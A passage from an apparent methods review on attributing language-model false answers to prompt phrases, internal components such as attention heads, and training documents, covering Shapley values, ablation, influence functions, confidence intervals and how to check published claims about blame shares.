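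A longer prompt brings back the problem of unusual combinations. Deleting words can leave text that no user would write, and errors on such text may be poor evidence about the original prompt. In Tong and colleagues' placebo test, even blanking out unrelated phrases lowered accuracy. Replacing a phrase with a plausible alternative is safer, and Sarpong and Commey mention paraphrases as possible baselines. They also note that exact Shapley values are generally infeasible with more than about 20 players, so the team would have to treat whole phrases as players or sample the orders. Integrated gradients needs much less computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. Its straight line between the vectors that represent words also passes through points that correspond to no word.

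For one fixed language model, the attributions above are reproducible given the same prompts, settings and baseline, and enough runs, so the impossibility theorem doesn't limit what a team can learn about that model. The theorem could matter when the team compares versions of a model. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, five times with different random seeds and ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention they received from the model. For 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, the order flipped at a rate above 10%. For one such pair, "not" and "bad", the rate was 40%.

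They call this evidence preliminary, and attention is a doubtful measure of importance. Biccari and colleagues cite studies in which changing the attention weights left the output unchanged, or removing a word with high attention made little difference. A team that relies on a commercial model can't retrain it 25 times, but it can rerun its prompts whenever the provider releases a new version and treat the earlier attributions as a description of the earlier model.

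## Attributing outputs to internal components and training examples

Attribution to the prompt shows which words changed an answer, but not which parts of the model produced a false claim or which training documents it came from. Researchers with access to a model's internals or its training data can investigate these questions by removing components or documents and seeing what changes. Because they choose what to remove, the obstacle is redundancy between factors rather than correlation. Like correlation, redundancy makes first-in and last-in contributions disagree.

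### Removing and inserting components

The most studied of a language model's many small components are attention heads, which move information between words, and neurons. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation (its numerical output) with zero, with its average over ordinary text, or with its value on an unrelated prompt. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from a run on a chosen second prompt. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "The manager" with "is". A researcher runs the model on "The managers", saves one component's activation, and copies it into the first run. If this makes "are" more likely, the component affects how the model chooses between singular and plural.

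To study a false answer, a team can pair a leading question that the model gets wrong with a neutral version that it gets right. In a removal test, the team runs the model on the leading question but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the neutral run. An insertion test does the reverse, putting the component's activation from the leading run into a run on the neutral question.

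Suppose two attention heads can each produce the false answer. One copies the presupposition from the question, and the other retrieves a related falsehood learned in training. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the error. Inserting either head alone into the neutral run causes the error. Removal therefore measures a head's last-in contribution, which is 0, and insertion measures its first-in contribution, which is 1. The Shapley value averages the two and gives each head one half.

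| Effect on the error (invented) | Either head suffices | Both heads needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one head (last-in) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Inserting one head (first-in) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Removing both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each head | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley shares are the same in every column, but the team has to disable both heads to fix the first case and only one to fix the second.

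Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three patterns OR, AND and ADDER gates. Most methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, rely on removal, so they miss OR gates or find only one branch of them. Chen and colleagues use both removal and insertion. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only removal finds it, to an OR gate if only insertion does, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

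The classification was tested on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Cutting one connection of a supposed OR gate had little effect. Cutting two connections did about as much damage as cutting one in AND gates, and much more in ADDER gates. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. These results are good evidence that the classification reflects real structure, although it depends on the two searches keeping similar numbers of connections. If the removal search keeps many more, some additive connections end up labelled as AND.

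### Backup components

Chen and colleagues built on Mueller's argument that tests of single components systematically miss redundant causes. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, the breakage doesn't depend on either rock alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, one rock arrives first, and the second would have broken the bottle if the first had missed.

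Most of the evidence at the time concerned preemption. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer's effect grew to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this "self-repair" across model sizes and families, but it was imperfect, so ablation still had a small, noticeable effect. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add.

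A Shapley value calculated from the final output is the same whether the backup component contributed in the original run or took over only after the other component was ablated. Either component alone would be enough to produce the output, so each gets half the blame. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to look at what the backup was doing before the ablation.

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads contribute heavily to that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's margin in favour of the right name is 2.57 and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage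 as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues look for such backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. In the two-head example, this growth is the first-in contribution minus the last-in contribution, which is 1 if either head suffices and 0 if the effects add. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Their method needs the main heads as a starting point, so it can't find redundancy when none of the heads involved are known.

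Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, they weakened and reversed it in steps. If a backup switched on when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested, the contribution instead changed roughly in a straight line:

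contribution = constant + slope × strength of the core signal

The slope was negative for 52 of them. These "counterweights" oppose the core signal even in normal operation, so deleting the signal also removes the opposition to it. One counterweight in Gemma-2 lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the normal run but raised it by 3.9 once the researchers reversed the core signal far enough.

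If a fact's rarity causes longer reasoning, and that reasoning helps, the extra reasoning offsets part of rarity's effect. Making the fact less rare therefore also removes that offset, and no mechanism has to detect the loss and compensate for it.

The two accounts imply different blame for the same component, because a dormant backup contributes nothing to the original answer, while a counterweight to a false claim was already reducing the error. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one true-or-false task, but they also found the straight-line pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads their method could reach. All seven were counterweights. On either account, ablating the main component alone understates what it does.

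Some circuits may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched again and found no strong, compact backup. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

### The influence of one training document

For training data, the equivalent of ablation is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one document, training the model again, and measuring how its behaviour changes. The result is noisy because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance. In one test, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 small models, using 50 random seeds, to measure the influence of 50 text sequences.

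Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. For a behaviour f, such as the probability of a false answer, and N training documents, the estimate for document i is

f without document i − f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's training loss on the document, and its gradient ∇ℓᵢ shows which parameter changes would increase that loss. Training on the document had been preventing these changes. H is the curvature of the average loss over the training data, which measures how sharply that loss rises with each change. The gradient ∇f converts the resulting shift in parameters into a change in behaviour.

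A small example shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose a model learns a single number by minimising squared error on the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, so it learns their mean, 5. Without the 8, it would learn 4, a change of −1, whereas the formula gives (5 − 8)/4 = −0.75. Without both the 6 and the 8, it would learn 3, a change of −2, but the formula's estimates for the two values add up to only −1. With millions of documents, the error from removing one becomes negligible, but the error from removing a large part of the data remains.

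The formula has other sources of error in real networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and that H is too large to invert exactly. Researchers must also choose which counterfactual to estimate: they can delete a document or give it more weight, and can retrain the model or only update it locally. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) points out that these choices can produce different rankings of documents even if every calculation is exact.

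Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, treats documents as joining the training set one at a time and assigns each its Shapley value. Calculating these values exactly would require training a new model on every subset of documents. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes In-Run Data Shapley, a version that reduces the computation by using a mathematical approximation instead of retraining.

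### Ten copies of a false claim

Suppose ten near-identical web pages give the wrong opening year for a bridge, and a model repeats the error if it trains on at least one of them. Removing one page changes nothing because the other nine still contain the error, but removing all ten stops the model from repeating it. Data Shapley averages each page's effect over the orders in which the pages could be added to the training set. In any order, only the first of the ten changes the output, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets a tenth of the credit.

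A model may need to see a claim several times before learning it. The next table varies the number of times required and adds Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

| Copies needed (invented) | Effect of removing one page | Effect of adding the first page | Pages to remove | Data Shapley, each page | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Causes the error | 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
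| 5 | None | None | 6 | 1/10 | 1/6 |
| 10 | Removes the error | None | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |

In the middle row, the removal and insertion tests both miss every page, so running both doesn't always reveal redundancy. Data Shapley gives every page a value of 1/10 in all three rows, although the team has to remove ten pages in one case and one in another. The degree of responsibility is more useful here because it is 1 divided by the number of pages to remove.

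A regression that uses data frequency as a factor avoids this division. It treats the ten pages as one variable with a value of 10 and estimates how errors change with that number. Tong and colleagues measured the same relationship when they varied the dose of misleading sentences. If a hundred pages repeated the claim, the model would probably learn it more firmly, but each page's share of the blame would drop to 1/100. A ranking of single documents can therefore place the most widely repeated falsehoods near the bottom.

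If a model gets a fact wrong because almost no training document states it, leave-one-out scores can't identify the cause. They only measure the effect of removing existing documents. To test for this cause, the team would have to add documents that state the fact and retrain, or estimate the effect of adding them.

Experiments confirm that a fact's sources are harder to find when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents containing invented facts, which it could not have learned elsewhere. They then measured the share of each fact's documents that appeared at the top of the influence ranking. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share found by TRAK, a popular method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, a more elaborate approximation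 of H, fell from 70% to 45%.

The loss function is part of the reason. If the model predicts a word with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. When the model assigns a word a probability of 99%, that factor is only 0.01, so a document that states a well-learned fact barely affects the calculation. This is reasonable for estimating what one more copy would teach the model, but unhelpful for finding out where it learned the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points. A plain keyword search also did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

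### Predicting the effect of removing a group

A team cleaning its data will usually remove many documents at once. The standard estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. For the ten pages, if one copy is enough to produce the output, the removal effects sum to 0 and the insertion effects sum to 10. The true effect of the group is 1. In the helpful-depth case, the sums of the last-in and first-in contributions to R² also fell on either side of the true total.

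*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of documents, which is positive if the two push the model's behaviour in similar directions. The corrected estimates matched the results of actual retraining much more closely in six tests, but the models were small and none was a language model.

*Linear datamodeling*, a common check on influence estimates, would rarely expose the problem. It retrains a model on random subsets of the data and correlates the results with the summed influences. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text. A random half leaves out all ten copies of a claim only about once in 1,024 tries, so a method could score well without being tested on that case, which is the one that matters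 here.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how small language models learn 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself". For each point, they set aside sentences that contained the construction itself, ranked the rest by influence, removed the top 60,000 (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained. For all 15 points and all five models, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than it did after they removed similar sentences at random. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

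Influence functions can therefore identify a large group of sentences that matters. For the five points with enough examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 random sentences that contained the construction, which did less damage. Many such sentences may have remained in the corpus, which would make the removed ones redundant.

The results for facts are weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported the facts they were testing. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model missed 261 facts that the first got right, about 40% of the first model's correct answers, but got right roughly 160 that the first missed. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to name Warsaw instead of Prague as the Czech capital. Some of these differences are probably due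 to chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

Influence functions were then tested on the facts that depended on the removed sentences. On average, at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact mentioned both of its halves, such as Paris and France. With one method, 66% mentioned only one half. Such sentences may still affect the answer by making "Paris" more likely in general. Even so, these rankings aren't yet reliable enough for a company to attribute a false claim to a particular page. It is safer to start by searching for the claim and removing every page that makes it, then retrain the model to check that the error is gone.

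### Tracing a false answer to phrases in the prompt

Information in a prompt can also be redundant. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information at a time and counts it as non-influential if the model's answer stays the same. If two retrieved passages make the same false claim, neither counts as influential. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) includes a version of its method that scores groups, such as all the words in a passage, and the two passages could be scored together as one group.

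Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for a trigger instead: a set of words, not necessarily adjacent, that brings back the same false answer in many different prompts. They measure the association between trigger and falsehood as

Ψ = log [P(falsehood in the answer, given the trigger in the prompt) / P(falsehood in the answer)]

If a falsehood appears in 2% of all answers and in 40% of answers to prompts with the trigger, Ψ is log 20, or about 3.

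To estimate Ψ, Sun and colleagues create 512 versions of the prompt by randomly replacing words with related ones. They score each word on its own, keep the 20 best, try adding each remaining word to those, and repeat. Random replacement breaks the correlations between words, much as assigning reasoning budgets at random breaks the correlation between rarity and depth.

They compared the triggers with the words that other methods rated most important. In each case they kept half of the prompt's words, filled the gaps with new text in four ways, and checked how often the same falsehood returned.

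| Method | Llama-70B | Olmo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| Gradient version of SHAP | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| LIME (fits a simple model around one prompt) | 15.9% | 19.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o summarised the wrong paper, a famous one on training neural networks, when given a web address. It named the same paper when given a similar address surrounded by random words.

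The comparison favours the trigger search because that method looks for words that work across contexts, while the others try to explain one particular prompt. The comparison also tests only inserting the trigger, not removing it. It shows that the trigger is often enough to produce the falsehood, but removing it from the original prompt might not prevent the error, because another phrase might be enough too.

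Olmo's training corpus is public, so Sun and colleagues could look for the same associations there. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the falsehood. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the falsehood in the model. This is good evidence that many of these errors reflect associations in the training data, but it doesn't identify the documents responsible. A very common phrase could also score highly on both measures without any special link to the trigger.

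### Proposals for a unified framework

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution to input features, training data and internal components is one problem. The methods all score contributions to a given output and differ only in what they score. The examples above support this, since dividing blame between two heads or among ten web pages is hard in the same way as dividing it between two copies of rarity in a regression. A remedy for one kind of attribution, such as grouping duplicates, is therefore worth trying on the others.

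An earlier proposal, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), distinguishes two meanings of "attribution" and combines them in one framework. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds the training data that led the model to make it. The distinction also applies to the experiments on training data, where Yu and colleagues mostly measured whether a method finds documents that state a fact, while Dai and colleagues measured what happened when they removed the sentences.

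A shared framework doesn't make the scores comparable across levels. Suppose the model repeats the wrong opening year only because ten pages taught it the claim, two heads retrieve it, and a phrase in the prompt triggers those heads. Removing any one of these causes (all ten pages, both heads, or the phrase) would prevent the error, so each could receive 100% of the blame. If the team treated the three causes as players in one Shapley calculation, each would get a third. If it also listed a set of neurons that the heads depend on, each would get a quarter, although nothing about the model had changed.

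## Reporting a division of blame and checking someone else's

A share of blame depends on the list of factors, the rule and the mix of prompts, so nobody can judge it from the percentage alone. For the helpful-depth case, a team would need to report at least this:

| Item | Helpful-depth case (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Which repair would lower average falsity most? |
| Sample | Random live traffic, with refusals counted separately |
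| Causal diagram | Rarity raises falsity and lengthens reasoning; longer reasoning lowers falsity; leading phrasing raises falsity; no unmeasured common causes |
| Correlations among factors | Rarity and depth 0.8, all others 0 |
| Explained variance (R²) | 0.298 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.702 |

It would then give the results for each factor:

| Factor | First-in | Last-in | Shapley share | Coefficient | Correlation with falsity |
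|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.194 | 0.130 | 0.162 | +0.6 | +0.44 |
| Phrasing | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| Depth | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.046 | −0.2 | +0.28 |
| Total | 0.362 | 0.234 | 0.298 | | |

The gap between the first-in and last-in columns shows how much the choice of rule can change a cause's share. Phrasing has no gap, so its 0.09 is safe to quote. Depth explains more than five times as much when entered first as when entered last, and its coefficient and correlation have opposite signs, so its 0.046 needs an explanation. The last column takes no extra work to add. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* repeats long-standing advice to report it or something equivalent, because comparing it with the coefficient can reveal collinearity and suppressors.

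Published work often omits the first few items. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* reviewed 234 health studies that reported using causal diagrams. Only 21% stated which effect they were trying to estimate, and 62% made a diagram available.

The team should also choose its rule before it sees the shares. Järviniemi and colleagues preregistered their research questions and released their code and transcripts, so a sceptic can recompute the shares another way. If the report includes SHAP values, it should name the value function and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for such attributions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

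### Resampling questions, not answers

Suppose the team asks 1,000 questions ten times each. It has 10,000 answers, but the ten answers to each question share that question's rarity and whatever else makes it hard. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treating repeated answers as independent understates the standard error. It cites Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, for measurements of the problem.

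The size of the error is easy to estimate for a factor that is constant within each question, such as rarity in a regression by itself. With m answers per question and a correlation of c between the errors on the same question, the variance of the coefficient grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 10,000 answers are then equivalent to about 2,700 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.9 times the one that ordinary software reports. More repeats of the same questions could raise the 2,700 to at most about 3,300, so going beyond that requires new questions.

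The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole questions, so that each resample contains 1,000 questions drawn with replacement and all ten answers to each. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated shares. Kaplan (2026) resamples this way in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* because most of the study's questions have six paraphrases with correlated answers.

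Questions can also have something in common with each other, such as a source document. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four language models using 1,200 pairs of research proposals from 200 sets, where the six pairs in each set share background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. Clustering therefore doesn't always change the conclusion, but a team can't know whether it does without checking.

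Bootstrapping doesn't capture uncertainty from choices that stayed the same throughout the study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates errors that shrink with more questions, prompt variants or repeats from errors due to the model, the temperature and the scoring method. Errors of the second kind shrink only if the team varies those choices too. A team with only one grader should regrade a subset with another and report how much the shares of blame change.

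### Intervals from a formula

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, derive confidence intervals for LMG shares without resampling. In large samples, the errors in the sample correlations follow a joint normal distribution with a known covariance. Each R² is a smooth function of those correlations, and each share is a weighted sum of R² values, so the shares are approximately normal too. They assume that the observations are independent and come from a distribution shaped like the normal, possibly with heavier tails.

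For the helpful-depth case, with normally distributed data and one answer to each of 800 questions, the formula gives:

| Factor | Shapley share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.162 | 0.124 to 0.199 |
| Phrasing | 0.090 | 0.056 to 0.124 |
| Depth | 0.046 | 0.032 to 0.060 |

In simulations with three factors, Fryer and colleagues' intervals contained the true share at least 85% of the time for samples of 10 or more. They recommend the formula over the bootstrap for samples of up to 50 or when computing time matters. When each question has repeated answers, bootstrapping over questions is better because the formula has no term for clustering.

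In two of the three simulation studies, the bootstrap interval never contained the true share when that share was zero. Adding a factor can't lower R² in a sample, so even a useless factor gets a slightly positive share in every resample. A bootstrap interval that stays above zero is therefore no evidence that a factor matters. A test of the factor's coefficient, or of what it explains alone, is more informative.

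Flexible predictors need other formulas. Gnasso's intervals for conditional Shapley importance worked well with independent features but much less well with correlated ones. At a correlation of 0.8 and 500 cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time for the two correlated features. At 0.9, coverage for one feature fell from 76% with 500 cases to 46% with 2,000, as the calculated standard error kept falling while the actual spread of the estimates barely shrank.

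Gnasso advises reporting one importance for the whole correlated group, or using a bootstrap variance, once correlations reach about 0.9, but the results at 0.8 suggest doing so at lower correlations too. For the interventional version, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives intervals for summaries such as the mean squared SHAP value.

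### When to report a tie

It's tempting to call two factors tied whenever their intervals overlap, but that is too cautious. In the 800-question table, the intervals for phrasing and depth overlap slightly. The right test uses the difference between the shares:

z = difference / √(variance of one share + variance of the other − 2 × their covariance)

The difference here is 0.044, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.083, so phrasing ranks above depth. With 500 questions the interval would include zero, and the team should report a tie.

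In the no-effect case, phrasing leads depth by only 0.01. The team would need about 15,000 independent questions to tell that difference from zero. Even then, the lead would mean little, because depth leads when each factor is alone in the regression. A team should therefore declare a tie, even if the gap is statistically significant, when it is too small to affect any decision or when reasonable rules rank the factors differently.

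Ties in a ranking can be reported as ranges of ranks. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) gives each feature such a range and allows differences below a margin to be ignored. In the no-effect case, rarity would have rank 1, and phrasing and depth would each have ranks 2 to 3.

Long lists need stricter tests. The 24 prompt features in *PHRBench* form 276 pairs, so if the features were equally important, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 14 false differences. When comparing models, *evalci* handles this problem by correcting for every pairwise comparison, including those the user might not report.

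### From shares to repairs

A share doesn't say what a repair would achieve. In the helpful-depth case, if the coefficients are causal and rarity causes the longer reasoning, changing each factor by one standard deviation has these effects:

| Repair | Change in falsity | Factor's share of R² |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rarity, letting reasoning shorten | −0.44 | 54% |
| Lower rarity, holding reasoning length fixed | −0.60 | 54% |
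| Make phrasing less leading | −0.30 | 30% |
| Reason more | −0.20 | 16% |

The order matches the shares, but the shares exaggerate the gap between phrasing and depth, and they don't show that depth should go up.

No single regression gives all of these effects. In a regression that includes both depth and rarity, the coefficient for depth is a total effect because the regression controls for rarity, a common cause, but the coefficient for rarity is only a direct effect because depth is held fixed. Reading every coefficient in one table as the same kind of effect is known as the Table 2 fallacy, a term that *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces to a 2013 article by Westreich and Greenland. *Reflection on modern methods* advises that estimating the effect of a different cause generally requires a different model. Here, the team would drop depth from the regression to get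 rarity's total effect of 0.44.

One standard deviation is also not equally easy to achieve for every factor. Suppose the team gets these estimates for the first year, with changes in standard deviations:

| Repair (invented costs) | Feasible change | Cost | Fall in falsity | Fall per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add documents and retrain | Rarity −0.25 | $200,000 | 0.11 | 0.0055 |
| Rewrite the prompts | Phrasing −0.5 | $20,000 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
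| Raise the reasoning budget | Depth +0.5 | $40,000 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

Changing the factor with the largest share of the blame now gives the least improvement for the resources required. Rewriting the prompts gives the most, and adding more reasoning comes second, even though reasoning depth has the smallest share.

The three benefits add up only because the equation is additive. When failures need several causes at once, the first repair changes the benefit of the second. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes the sequential attributable fraction, which measures the extra benefit of removing one cause after others have been removed. In the earlier example where every failure needed both a rare fact and a misleading prompt, rewording the prompts prevents all 250 failures, so adding documents afterwards has no further benefit. A team should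 therefore re-estimate the remaining benefits after each repair.

Some papers base advice about repairs directly on variance shares. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tested language models that score classroom transcripts. The choice of model explained about 7% of the variance in squared error and the choice of prompt about 2%, and the paper concludes that switching models or refining prompts won't reliably fix the errors. That conclusion is reasonable for the models and prompts it tested, but the variance shares are weaker evidence about untested prompts, because a flaw common to all the tested prompts would contribute nothing to the variance.

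### Checking a published claim

Suppose a report states that "phrasing accounts for 30% of failures". A reader should start by asking what the 30% is a percentage of.

| Possible meaning | What follows |
|---|---|
| 30% of explained variance | The share of all variance is smaller, and no number of failures follows |
| 30% of total variance | Phrasing separates bad answers from good ones fairly well in this sample |
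| 30% of failures are preventable | Fixing the phrasing would prevent 30 of every 100 failures, if the effect is causal |
| 30% of failures had leading prompts | Nothing follows without the rate among safe answers |

The helpful-depth case would produce this headline, since phrasing's 0.09 is 30% of the R² of 0.298. But 0.09 is only 9% of the total variance, and the outcome was a falsity score, not a count of failures.

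If the 30% is the proportion of failures that had leading prompts, the preventable part is smaller. If leading prompts fail twice as often as comparable neutral ones, rewording them would prevent half of those failures, or 15% of the total. If they fail equally often, rewording would prevent none.

If the 30% is a preventable fraction, the fractions for the other causes need not add up to 70%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* notes that the fractions for ischaemic heart disease add up to almost 270%. The reader should also check the baseline. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Calculated separately, the fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44.5% of cases. The separate calculations are wrong because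 they treat everyone without the exposure in question as if they had the lowest risk. Measured against the actual number of cases, the fractions are about 11% and 33%, which add up to the combined fraction.

Next, the reader should check whether phrasing is correlated with the other factors. If it is uncorrelated with them and the effects are additive, as in the running example, every rule gives the same share. If it is correlated, the first-in and last-in contributions show how much the choice of rule matters. Contributions of 28% and 32% would make the claim robust, whereas 55% and 5% would mean that the 30% is mostly a product of averaging.

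The division of blame also depends on the range of prompts tested, as any share of variance does. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* classifies models by whether their hallucinations vary with the prompt. It takes low variation in one DeepSeek model as a sign of internal limitations, but low variation could also mean that the tested prompts shared a weakness.

Random sampling can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spacing, paraphrases and other changes that preserve the meaning. They report that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. Because they ran each version once, they describe the figure as an upper bound that may include random variation. If a model guessed every answer at random, this measure would attribute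 all of the variance in its performance to wording.

Even without noise, a cause can explain a large share of the variance and still have a small average effect. Prompt changes accounted for over 25% of the variance in the commercial models, but the most harmful change of each type lowered accuracy by an average of only 2.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5. Suppose that under every wording, a model gets the same 89 of 100 questions right and the same 3 wrong. It gets each of the other 8 right under half of the wordings, and under any one wording it gets 4 of those 8 right. Wording then explains about 31% of the variance in correctness, but accuracy is 93% under every wording, so no choice of wording would reduce the number of failures.

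The reader should also ask for an interval and the number of separate questions it is based on. In the helpful-depth case, phrasing's 30% share of R² has a 95% interval of about 20% to 40% with 800 questions, and roughly 1% to 59% with 100. If the report gives only the number of answers, the interval may be too narrow.

The last check is whether anyone reworded the prompts and counted the failures again. If not, the 30% blamed on leading prompts may be due to something that often accompanies them, such as obscure subjects. If someone did, and failures on the same questions fell from 100 to 70, the claim holds for that rewording and that traffic, and the reader can compare the effort of rewording with that of other repairs.
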